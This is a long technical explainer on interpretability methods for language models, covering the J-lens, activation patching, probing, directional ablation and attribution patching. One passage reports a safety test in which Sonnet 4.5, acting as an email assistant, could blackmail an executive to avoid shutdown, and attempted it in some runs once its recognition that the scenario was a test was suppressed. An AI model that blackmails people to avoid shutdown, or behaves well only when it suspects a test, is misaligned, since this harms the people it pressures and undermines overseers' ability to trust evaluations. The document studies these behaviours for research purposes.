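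One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word was in the prompt. On 50 such prompts, similar replacements produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To test whether the "ant" vector simply contained some of the answer "6", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly, and varied the layers at which they made each change. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 uses the animal before it has worked out the number. This may not hold everywhere, because in an outside reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of exchange were about equally effective on some prompts.

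If a vector represents a concept, exchanging it for another concept's vector should work across many questions. In the best case, replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

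Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. For each hidden concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into two parts, a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it gave the intended answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also kept the swap from affecting the J-lens part. Much of what such a probe detects may therefore have little influence on the answer.

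These exchanges are large interventions, applied at every token and across many layers, so they provide the same kind of evidence as patching. The gradients only supplied the directions. An average first-order effect was a useful guide to what a large change would do, but 30–46% of the two-step prompts failed, so the large change still has to be tested directly.

### Concepts that are readable but unused

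In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

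The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but the exchange changed the result only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. A causal effect measured on one task may therefore not predict the effect on another.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When someone asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. Anthropic's researchers warn that the lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way.

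They also applied the method to a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. The lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. Normally, the model's written reasoning mentioned in 71% of runs that this was a test, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Removing the directions for such words reduced the mentions to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

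This shows that the removal affects behaviour, but the experiment can't fully separate two possible explanations. The researchers conclude that the model's recognition of the test had been restraining it. However, removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what a model writes in its reasoning influences what it does next.

### Tests on smaller models

In an informal test on GPT-2, the J-lens showed no benefit over the logit lens. The test scored each lens by how highly it ranked the token the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Leaving out more early tokens when fitting the J-lens improved its rankings in the early layers up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

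This result agrees with Anthropic's comparison, in which the J-lens was the worst at predicting the next token. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens. The J-lens did worse on the following five tokens too, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions. Neither measure tests whether a lens finds hidden concepts, so the GPT-2 results don't contradict the main claim for the J-lens. They show that the J-lens is a poor choice for tracking a model's developing prediction, at least in GPT-2.

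Wang and Reid tested for hidden concepts, mainly in Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. A Mamba model carries a running summary of the text, called its recurrent state, from token to token instead of using attention. Its residual stream therefore holds only part of what a layer passes on. A lens scores 1 if it always ranks the hidden concept first. In Mamba-2, a J-lens on the residual stream scored 0.475 on multi-step questions, 0.460 on arithmetic and only 0.058 on word associations. A second J-lens, fitted to the recurrent state, did better on all six kinds of prompt and reached 0.795 on arithmetic.

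Their interventions were less successful, and exchanging concepts redirected answers only to a limited and variable extent. This was partly because an activation can have a negative amount of the original concept. One common version of the exchange then turns a negative amount of "Canada" into a negative amount of "Brazil", which pushes the model away from "Brazil". Correcting for the sign helped all five models tested name the new concept when asked for an item in a category.

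The correction didn't consistently help with questions that required a further step. If the hidden concept was Brazil and the edit changed it to Mexico, the right answer to a question about the language would be "Spanish", but the models often just output the name of the new concept. This failure is to be expected with a J-lens vector, because the derivative behind it measures how strongly a direction makes the model output a word, which doesn't guarantee that later layers will use the direction as the concept itself.

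### Reading and intervening in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared three methods on both tasks. They used Minerva-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, trained mainly on Italian and English. They placed falsehoods about 25 facts in 125 prompts. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 prompts, most of which slipped it in while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

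The researchers checked whether the true answer, such as "Paris", was among a lens's top ten tokens at layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. For 25 of the errors, they also removed a direction from the activations at these layers and checked whether the new reply contained the true answer.

| Method | True answer detected | True answer restored (automatic check) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 25 of 29 | 13 of 25 |
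| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | 12 of 25 |
| Linear probe | 14 of 29 | 0 of 25 |

The researchers used the two lenses to remove the direction for the false word, such as "London". Human annotators who didn't know which direction had been removed accepted 11 of the J-lens corrections and none from removing a random direction. They judged three replies worse than before.

Davide and Collovà conclude that the J-lens is worth fitting for reading but not for intervening. The claim about intervening is well supported for this model, since the two lenses were almost tied at it. The claim about reading rests on four prompts. In each, the J-lens ranked the true answer eighth or ninth, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. The researchers acknowledge that a gap this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). They also report no false-positive rate for either lens, and "Paris" might appear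 in the top ten only because the prompt mentions the capital of France.

Anthropic's experiments showed a clearer advantage for the J-lens in interventions. Removing J-lens directions disturbed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions on multi-step questions, and exchanges along J-lens directions succeeded more often. The range of layers may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Minerva-7B, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings from 64% of the depth onward, so directions from these layers should have similar effects. Davide and Collovà also fitted their lens on 100 passages instead of 1,000, though Anthropic's results suggest that this reduces the lens's quality only slightly.

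The probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer, about a third of the way through the network. The researchers removed its direction in the later layers, where its accuracy was only about 61%, and the replies changed in 3 of the 25 cases. The direction therefore contributed little to these false replies. But it was a direction for false premises in general, not for the word "London", so removing it would not specifically favor "Paris". Training a separate probe for each false answer would have made the comparison fairer.

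## What patching shows about a layer

The J-lens experiments changed activations along chosen directions. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one run into another, so it doesn't require a hypothesis about which direction carries a concept.

### Patching step by step

The researcher starts with two matched prompts, which should differ only in the property under study. Take "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a melon?", and suppose the model refuses only the lock question. By convention, the lock prompt is "clean" because it produces the behaviour under study, and the melon prompt is "corrupted". To test layer 14 at the last token, the researcher then does the following:

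1. Run the model on the lock prompt (the source run) and save the layer-14 activation at the last token.
2. Run the model on the melon prompt (the recipient run) as far as layer 14.
3. Replace the activation at the last token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the refusal margin with that of the unpatched melon run.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds activations that carry the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds activations that carry the language. Neither patch detects anything the two prompts share. The lock and melon prompts differ in both topic and harmfulness, so a large effect could come from either.

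The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, handles unequal lengths by copying only up to the length of the shorter text. Jailbreaks are hard to match because they often reword the whole request.

Causal tracing needs no second prompt because it adds noise to the first, but the result depends on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the method of corruption can change the conclusions, and recommends replacing tokens with other tokens. It also gives tentative evidence that some methods put the model into states it would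 not normally reach.

### Calculating recovery

Researchers usually express the effect as a share of the original difference between the two prompts:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the refusal margin is 3 for the lock prompt and −1 for the melon prompt, and the patch raises the melon prompt's margin to 2. Recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged. Recovery is below 0 if the patch lowers the melon prompt's margin, and above 1 if the patch raises it above the lock prompt's margin.

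The formula becomes unstable when the two margins are close. If they were 3 and 2.8, a change of only 0.1 would count as a recovery of 0.5. Researchers therefore need pairs whose margins clearly differ.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities. Adding 2 to one logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a margin can also rise because the patch has damaged the model. If patching in an activation that contains nothing about refusal makes the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" equal, the melon prompt's margin moves from −1 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.25. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

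### Restoring and corrupting

Patching also works in the other direction, with the melon activation copied into the lock run. If that run's margin falls from 3 to 1, the patch has removed half the difference.

Restoring an activation, which the literature calls denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back. Corrupting the activation, or noising, tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers, and both answers apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

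Imagine that refusal depends on two components, A and B, and that the melon prompt activates neither. The results depend on how the model combines them:

| How the model combines A and B | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses only if both are active | No effect | Refusal breaks down |
| It refuses if either is active | Refusal returns | No effect |

Researchers would miss A in the first case if they only restored activations, and in the second if they only corrupted them. Real models often resemble the second case. When researchers disable an attention head, backup heads sometimes compensate for part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so corrupting the original head would show only about 30% of it.

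Restoring a layer's activations also brings back everything that the source run computed up to that layer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", although the model needed the head and both words to activate it. Similarly, high recovery at layer 14 shows that the necessary information is present by that layer, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

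### Ablation and steering

Patching is one of several ways to change an activation h. In this table, h′ is an activation from another run, u is a direction of length 1, and α is a number the researcher chooses.

| Intervention | New activation | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | h′ | Replacing one prompt's state with another's |
| Zero or mean ablation | 0, or an average activation | Losing everything specific to this activation |
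| Directional ablation | h − (h · u)u | Losing the part of the activation along u |
| Steering | h + αu | Pushing the activation along u |

Zero ablation destroys all the information in the activation, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to refusal. It also creates a state the model may never have encountered. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations, because it can change one property while controlling for others and tends to keep activations closer to normal. Even so, patching combines activations from different prompts, and this mixture may itself be unusual.

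Steering shows that a direction can influence the output. However, with a large enough α, steering can change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction normally.

### How position shapes the profile

Suppose a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at layer 14, at every token position. The later layers now receive exactly what they received in the source run, so they predict the same first token. The same is true at layer 3 or layer 25. Recovery is 1 at every layer, and the profile gives no information about where the model computes anything. (Longer replies can still diverge, because as the model writes further tokens, its early layers still attend to the recipient prompt.)

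Profiles become informative when the patch covers only some positions, and their shape depends on which ones. The lock and melon prompts end with the same formatting token, so patching that position at layer 0 restores nothing. Patching it at the final layer restores everything, because the model predicts the first token of its reply from that activation. The profile must therefore rise from 0 to 1 in any model, and only the location of the rise is informative. At the position of "lock" or "melon", the profile must fall instead, because a patch at layer 0 is equivalent to changing the word in the prompt, while a patch at the final layer is too late to affect the next token.

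Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured such a fall in 22 open models. Each conversation contained a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", a "Yes" or "No" supplied as the model's own answer, and then another question about chess. The supplied answer shifted the model's answer to the second question. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the "Yes" or "No" token, so Armstrong could patch that token at one layer at a time and measure how much of the shift the patch reproduced.

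In the Qwen models, the patch reproduced nearly the whole shift until 35–65% of the network's depth, and then its effect dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the decline began at 15–30% and was gradual. A patch loses its effect once later tokens carry information about the first answer, so someone who patched only the first answer's token in the late layers could wrongly conclude that the first answer no longer mattered.

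### Ceiling and random controls

Some patches must give a recovery of 1, so they can be used to check the code. In Armstrong's experiments, replacing the answer's starting vector should have reproduced the entire shift, and the measured share was between 0.996 and 1.011. A value well below 1 would point to a mistake, such as reading activations from one place and writing them to another.

*Refit the Probe* describes a mistake of this kind. A Mamba block returns its own update and the earlier residual stream separately, so if a researcher saves only the stream, the result is one block out of date. The code would run without warning, but the error was 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the network and more than 90% at either end.

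A random control measures how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Armstrong found the direction that distinguishes "Yes" from "No" on average, then removed it at every position across a range of layers. In the 19 chat models, this left between −3% and 15% of the shift, while removing a random direction left 75–106%. Arbitrary damage could therefore explain the loss of up to a quarter of the shift in some models, but not the loss of nearly all of it. A random direction is still a weak control, and stricter tests use matched directions or activations from the wrong source prompt.

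### When one position is not enough

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (ICLR 2026), Cheng and Zhang studied how a model infers a task from examples. A prompt might show five words, each followed by its uppercase version, and then a new word. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and the eight tasks included repeating a word, counting its letters and giving its opposite.

A simple probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onward. The researchers then averaged the activations at that token over ten prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts for another. The model never switched to the inserted task at any of the 28 layers (0% transfer). Setting the activation to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce accuracy on the original task.

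Replacing the activations of all the examples at once had a much larger effect. When the examples showed how to repeat a word and the inserted activations came from uppercase prompts, the model wrote the new word in capitals in 96% of 50 trials at layer 8. Replacing only the outputs in the examples gave 94%, and replacing only the inputs gave 0%. For three pairs of tasks that transferred well, the researchers also varied the number of output tokens they replaced:

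| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Redundancy would produce this result. Replacing one example leaves four others that demonstrate the original task, just as corrupting A has no effect while B still works. The failure at a single position therefore shows that the model didn't depend on that copy alone. The model may still use the information that the probe detected.

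Single-position patching doesn't always fail, despite the paper's title. The researchers tested the last token of the examples, a separator and the first token of the new word, but not the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Late interventions there can be very effective, as Rana's shifts between answer centroids showed.

The 96% figure is also far from typical. Only 7 of 56 task pairs reached 50% transfer, all of them among four tasks with short, regular outputs. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the model stores the format of the answer, since adding a full stop to the uppercase words reduced transfer to 0%. The paper reports an average of 16.7% across all pairs, but the values in its table for replacing all the example tokens average about 12%.

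For the uppercase and repetition pair, the transfer rate rose from 5% at layer 0 to 96% at layer 8, then fell to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. The late decline makes sense if the new word's tokens already carry the task information by then. The low rate at layer 0 probably results from averaging. Early activations mostly encode individual words, so averaging over ten prompts mixes unrelated words together. Activations from a single uppercase prompt might well have transferred the task at layer 0. The intermediate values are only approximate, since the paper reports rates such as 18% for layers with ten trials, which can only produce multiples of 10%.

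The controls support the main result. Random source activations and noise of the same size both gave 0%. But uppercase activations in shuffled positions still gave 55%, so the result depends only partly on their exact arrangement.

Cheng and Zhang also conclude that the new word's first token is necessary, because adding noise there reduced accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0–14. This is weak evidence about where the model represents the task, because the noise also damages information about the word itself, which the model needs to put the word in capitals.

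### Does removing a probe's direction test necessity?

Necessity matters to safety researchers because they may want to use a probe's direction to control a behaviour as well as to detect it. A proposal from April 2026 would require developers to show that removing the direction suppresses the behaviour. According to the proposal, the usual checks, detection and steering, aren't enough, because a strong push along a direction that is only correlated with the behaviour can also change what the model does.

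The experiments behind the proposal looked for directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used two methods, logistic regression and subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. The main results covered refusal in three models and sycophancy in one, so the two methods gave eight directions. Steering worked with all eight, but removing the direction reliably suppressed the behaviour for only four. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-averages direction increased refusals by 3 percentage points. After a correction for other variation among the prompts, removing the direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

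*Refit the Probe* (June 2026) argues that removing one direction doesn't test necessity, because it doesn't remove the information. The check is to train a new probe on the altered activations after removing the direction. In a small transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, probe accuracy was 100% before and after the removal. In a small Mamba model that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones (the parity task), it was 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

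Removing a probe's direction can have a large effect on a model's behaviour or none, and neither result shows whether the model could do without the information. Suppose an activation has two numbers that both store the same label y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If the model uses only the second number, its behaviour won't change, even though it needs y. If the model uses only the first, its behaviour will change, even though y is still available.

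*Refit the Probe* therefore uses a more thorough removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until the label is no longer readable or the number of directions reaches a limit. As a control, the paper removes the same number of random directions.

On parity and a task of combining permutations, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, where 100% would mean a fall to chance. INLP reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while the random control reduced it by at most 3.9%. On parity, INLP also reduced performance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, two larger pretrained models, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. The representations that seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed were therefore essential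 to the tasks.

INLP removes only information that a linear probe can read, and it often didn't remove all of that. In most of the small models and in 12 of 16 pretrained cases, it reached the limit on directions before the probe fell to chance, so complete removal might have done more damage. On the bracket task, it removed 100 of the small models' 128 dimensions, but removing 100 random directions also lowered some models' performance by more than 60%. The comparison at 32 directions was clearer, as the transformer lost 83% of its performance with INLP and 4% with the random control.

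Probe performance and the damage from removing one direction peaked at different layers. On the bracket task, Pythia-160M's probe did best at layer 11, while removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. Patching can succeed where removing a direction has no effect. At layer 22 of Mamba-130M, patching recovered 97.5% of the difference between clean and corrupted runs on parity and 98.4% on the bracket task.

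The April proposal and *Refit the Probe* address partly different questions. The April test directly measures whether removing a direction suppresses refusal or sycophancy, which is what someone trying to suppress them this way needs to know. But the proposal goes too far in treating failure as evidence that no linear direction at that layer can suppress the behaviour, because it tests only one or two candidate directions. To conclude that a model doesn't need the information, a researcher would have to show that the information was gone.

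*Refit the Probe* studied small models on artificial tasks, so its results may not carry over to refusal in chat models. Armstrong found that removing one direction can eliminate nearly all of an effect. But Armstrong removed it across a range of layers, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the signal.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a probed property can fail by leaving some of the property in place or by damaging other information. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) call avoiding the first failure completeness and avoiding the second selectivity. They found a trade-off between the two in every method they tested.

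They measure both with separate validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. The example in the 2024 preprint by Canby and colleagues is the sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT, an older language model, has to choose between "lock" and "locks". An intervention tries to change the subject from singular to plural without affecting the representation of "keys". For this kind of change:

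completeness = 1 − d(new reading of the subject, intended reading)

selectivity = 1 − d(new reading of "keys", old reading of "keys") / largest possible d

Here d is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0 even though it is perfectly selective. These are some of the preprint's results at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

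| Method | Change to the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches singular and plural, using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, using a linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

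Making an intervention stronger tended to make removal more complete at first, but eventually made it less selective. In a test of necessity, a null result may therefore only mean that removal was incomplete and the model used what was left, while a large effect may come from unselective removal that damaged something else.

The best method also depended on the layer. In the preprint, the nonlinear methods were most reliable in layers 1–9 and AlterRep in layers 10–12. AlterRep leads in the table, but the published version concludes that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its own method had perfect completeness throughout and was more reliable than three existing methods on all but one set of sentences.

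INLP's low completeness does not necessarily undermine *Refit the Probe*, which relies on INLP. The preprint's most reliable setting removed only 8 directions, while *Refit the Probe* removed up to 256 and reported how readable the label remained. Canby and colleagues also suggest that the problem is partly the idea of removal itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. A validation probe was never trained on an activation from such a sentence, so its output may not be meaningful.

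Validation probes check only the properties a researcher thought to measure. Armstrong looked for broader damage by measuring perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing the yes/no direction at every position raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by 1,440%. Leaving the first token untouched reduced the increase to 10%, and kept it to at most 1.3% in the other 18 chat models. The first token often receives a large share of a model's attention and carries unusually large activations, so removing even one direction there can disrupt much more than the intended behaviour.

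## Why the three measurements can disagree

Probing, gradients and patching can give conflicting results at the same layer, even when each is done correctly, because they estimate different quantities. These quantities coincide only under fairly strict conditions.

### What each method estimates

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, uses the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a study's question if someone could compute it exactly. An estimator is the procedure that approximates this quantity from data. More prompts make the estimate more precise, but they don't change which question it answers.

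As before, h is the layer-14 activation at the last token and m(h) is the refusal margin. With y for the label and a probe fitted by least squares, the estimands are:

| Method | Estimand | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, y) | An association between activations and labels across prompts |
| Gradient | g = ∇m(h) | A rate of change at one activation |
| Patch | m(h′) − m(h) | The effect of one finite replacement |

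Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and h′ is the activation from the source prompt. The probe's formula doesn't include the margin m, so even a perfect probe doesn't measure how the output depends on h. The gradient's formula includes m but no second activation, so it doesn't measure how much h changes between prompts.

Joshi and colleagues sort such questions using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as their example. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether activations predict refusal. The middle level covers interventions, such as patching. A patching effect at one layer doesn't make that layer the model's only refusal mechanism, and it may not extend to new jailbreaks. The highest level covers counterfactuals, such as which change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it.

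A gradient measures the model's sensitivity to infinitesimal interventions, so it is causal, but only locally. Joshi and colleagues warn against inferring a general causal role from it, because that sensitivity can depend on the input.

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The study judged claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the result doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

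### A toy model with five numbers

A small invented model makes the differences concrete. Each prompt has a hidden concept z, which is 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, equally often. The activation has five coordinates:

- a = z
- b = 3z
- c = 0.2 on every prompt
- d and e are each 1 or −1, with equal signs when z = 1 and opposite signs when z = −1, so that d·e = z

The model computes its output from four of them:

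m = 4 tanh(b) + 5c + 2de

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steep near 0 and almost flat below about −3 and above about 3, where it approaches −1 and 1. In the table, the recipient is a harmless prompt. For a, b and c, the patch copies one coordinate from a harmful prompt. For d, the patch reverses the coordinate's sign and leaves e unchanged. The predicted effect is the gradient times the change in the coordinate.

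| Coordinate | Can a linear probe read z from it? | Gradient | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes, perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | Yes, perfectly | 0.04 | 0.24 | 7.96 |
| c | No | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| d | No, even together with e | 2 or −2, average 0 | 4 (0 from the average gradient) | 4 |

A probe reads z equally well from a and b. By average gradient, c is the most important coordinate, while patching puts b first.

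The model never uses a, so a is like the unused information that a probe can detect in a real activation. The output depends heavily on b, but at −3 and 3 the curve is too flat for a tiny change in b to matter. The output is very sensitive to c, but patching c has no effect because its value is 0.2 on every prompt. Setting c to zero instead would lower the output by 1, so a causal effect is always relative to a stated intervention.

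The coordinates d and e encode the concept only in combination. Each equals 1 on half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, so a least-squares or logistic probe gives both a weight of zero. A nonlinear probe that could multiply them would recover z perfectly. The gradient for d is 2e, which is 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest. On any one prompt, it exactly predicts the effect of reversing the sign of d, because the output is linear in d when e is fixed. Averaging the gradient over prompts hides this effect because the positive and negative values cancel.

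The toy model also illustrates what Joshi and colleagues call identifiability, or whether the evidence can single out one answer. A probe with access to all five coordinates can recover z equally accurately from a, from b/3 or from any suitable mixture. Many fitting procedures penalise large weights, and these would give b three times the weight of a simply because b is three times as large. The probe's accuracy is therefore well determined, but its direction reflects the scale of the coordinates rather than how the model uses them.

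### When a readout and a gradient agree

A readout and an average gradient can nevertheless be the same. Stein's identity, which the statistician Charles Stein published in the 1970s and 1980s, connects the two.

Take an activation with a single coordinate h that follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The slope of the normal density p is p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ². Integration by parts then gives the average gradient of the output:

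E[m′(h)] = ∫ m′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ m(h) p′(h) dh = E[m(h)(h − μ)] / σ² = Cov(h, m) / Var(h)

The boundary term of the integration vanishes as long as m doesn't grow too fast. The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line for predicting m from h. With many coordinates, the same argument gives:

E[∇m(h)] = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, m)

This is the probe's formula with the model's output in place of the label. If the activations are Gaussian, a researcher could therefore estimate the average gradient without backpropagation, by fitting a linear regression of the outputs on the activations.

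According to *Stein's Method, Shrinkage Estimator, and SURE* (2023), a set of lecture slides, the equality holds in general only for the normal distribution, and other distributions need a modified version with different weights. The average gradient and the least-squares slope differ widely for coordinate b, which takes only the values −3 and 3. The gradient of 4 tanh(b) is about 0.04 at both values, but the least-squares slope of 4 tanh(b) on b is 7.96/6, or about 1.33, because the fitted line joins the points on the curve at −3 and 3. If b were normal with the same mean and variance, many values would fall on the steep middle part of the curve, and the average gradient and the slope would both be about 1.02.

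The derivation also assumes that the output depends on h alone, but the refusal margin also depends on the activations at other tokens, which later layers read through attention. If those activations vary together with h, the regression coefficients for h include their influence, even when the activations are Gaussian. In the toy model, the gradient for coordinate a is exactly 0, but a rises and falls with b and with d·e, so regressing the full output on a alone gives a least-squares slope of 5.98.

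Stein's identity also doesn't apply to a probe trained on a human label, because the identity concerns the model's output and the network doesn't compute the label. The probe's weights match the average gradient only if the label and the refusal margin have the same covariance with the activations. On ordinary prompts the two covariances may be close, since a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests. But a successful jailbreak is a harmful request with a low refusal margin, so the label and the margin disagree on the prompts that matter for safety.

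### From a gradient to a patch

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate a patch's effect, multiplying it by the source activation minus the recipient activation. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* to save computation. For one pair of prompts, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher tests. By comparison, *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, and exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each.

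The exact relationship between gradients and patching follows from calculus. If δ is the source activation minus the recipient's, then:

m(h + δ) − m(h) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(h + tδ) · δ dt

The effect of the patch is the average gradient along the straight line between the two activations, multiplied by δ. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the start of the line for the whole distance. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a series:

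error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of rates at which the gradient changes. If the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the distance, so it shrinks quickly as the patch gets smaller but can dominate the other terms when the patch is large.

For coordinate b, the gradient rises from 0.04 at −3 to 4 at 0 and falls back to 0.04 at 3. The first-order estimate uses only the gradient at −3, so it misses the steep part and gives 0.24, when the actual change is 7.96. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 1.65. Using the gradient at the midpoint instead gives 24, which is three times too high. An accurate estimate needs gradients from several points along the line, and each extra point requires another pass through the model.

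The midpoint gradient gives a better estimate when the curve is gentler. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the effect of replacing a whole activation, and found that midpoint estimates were close to that effect near the model's readout. It also showed mathematically that, for mirrored sets of swaps, the error from start-point gradients is about twice as large as the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. This rule holds only to leading order, so it can fail for a swap across a curve like tanh.

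### Saturation, cancellation and interaction

Attention provides a realistic version of coordinate b. An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that if the weight starts at 0.001, the score has to rise by about log(1/0.001), or 6.9, before the weight becomes large. A patch that raises the score by this amount brings the weight to 0.5, but the gradient estimate is only 0.008. Kramár and colleagues found that such saturated weights caused attribution patching to rank many components with large effects too low (false negatives). Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the later steps.

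How much this matters depends on the intervention. In the experiments of *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing whole activations kept 90% of its effect when the researchers froze the attention weights. But when they used a direction that an algorithm had learned for changing the output, its unintended effects ran largely through those weights. An optimised direction can push a score much further than swapping activations between two real prompts would, so it can trigger attention that the swap would not.

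Cancellation can also cause false negatives. Suppose a component raises the margin by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

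Coordinates can also interact. Suppose the source prompt has the same z as the harmless recipient but reverses both d and e. Their product stays the same, so the true effect is 0. The gradient estimate adds the effects of the two reversals, 4 each, and gives 8. The second-order term from the Hessian's entry for d and e is −8, which corrects the estimate to 0. Patching a full activation changes thousands of numbers at once, so it can involve many such interactions.

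### How large the errors are in real models

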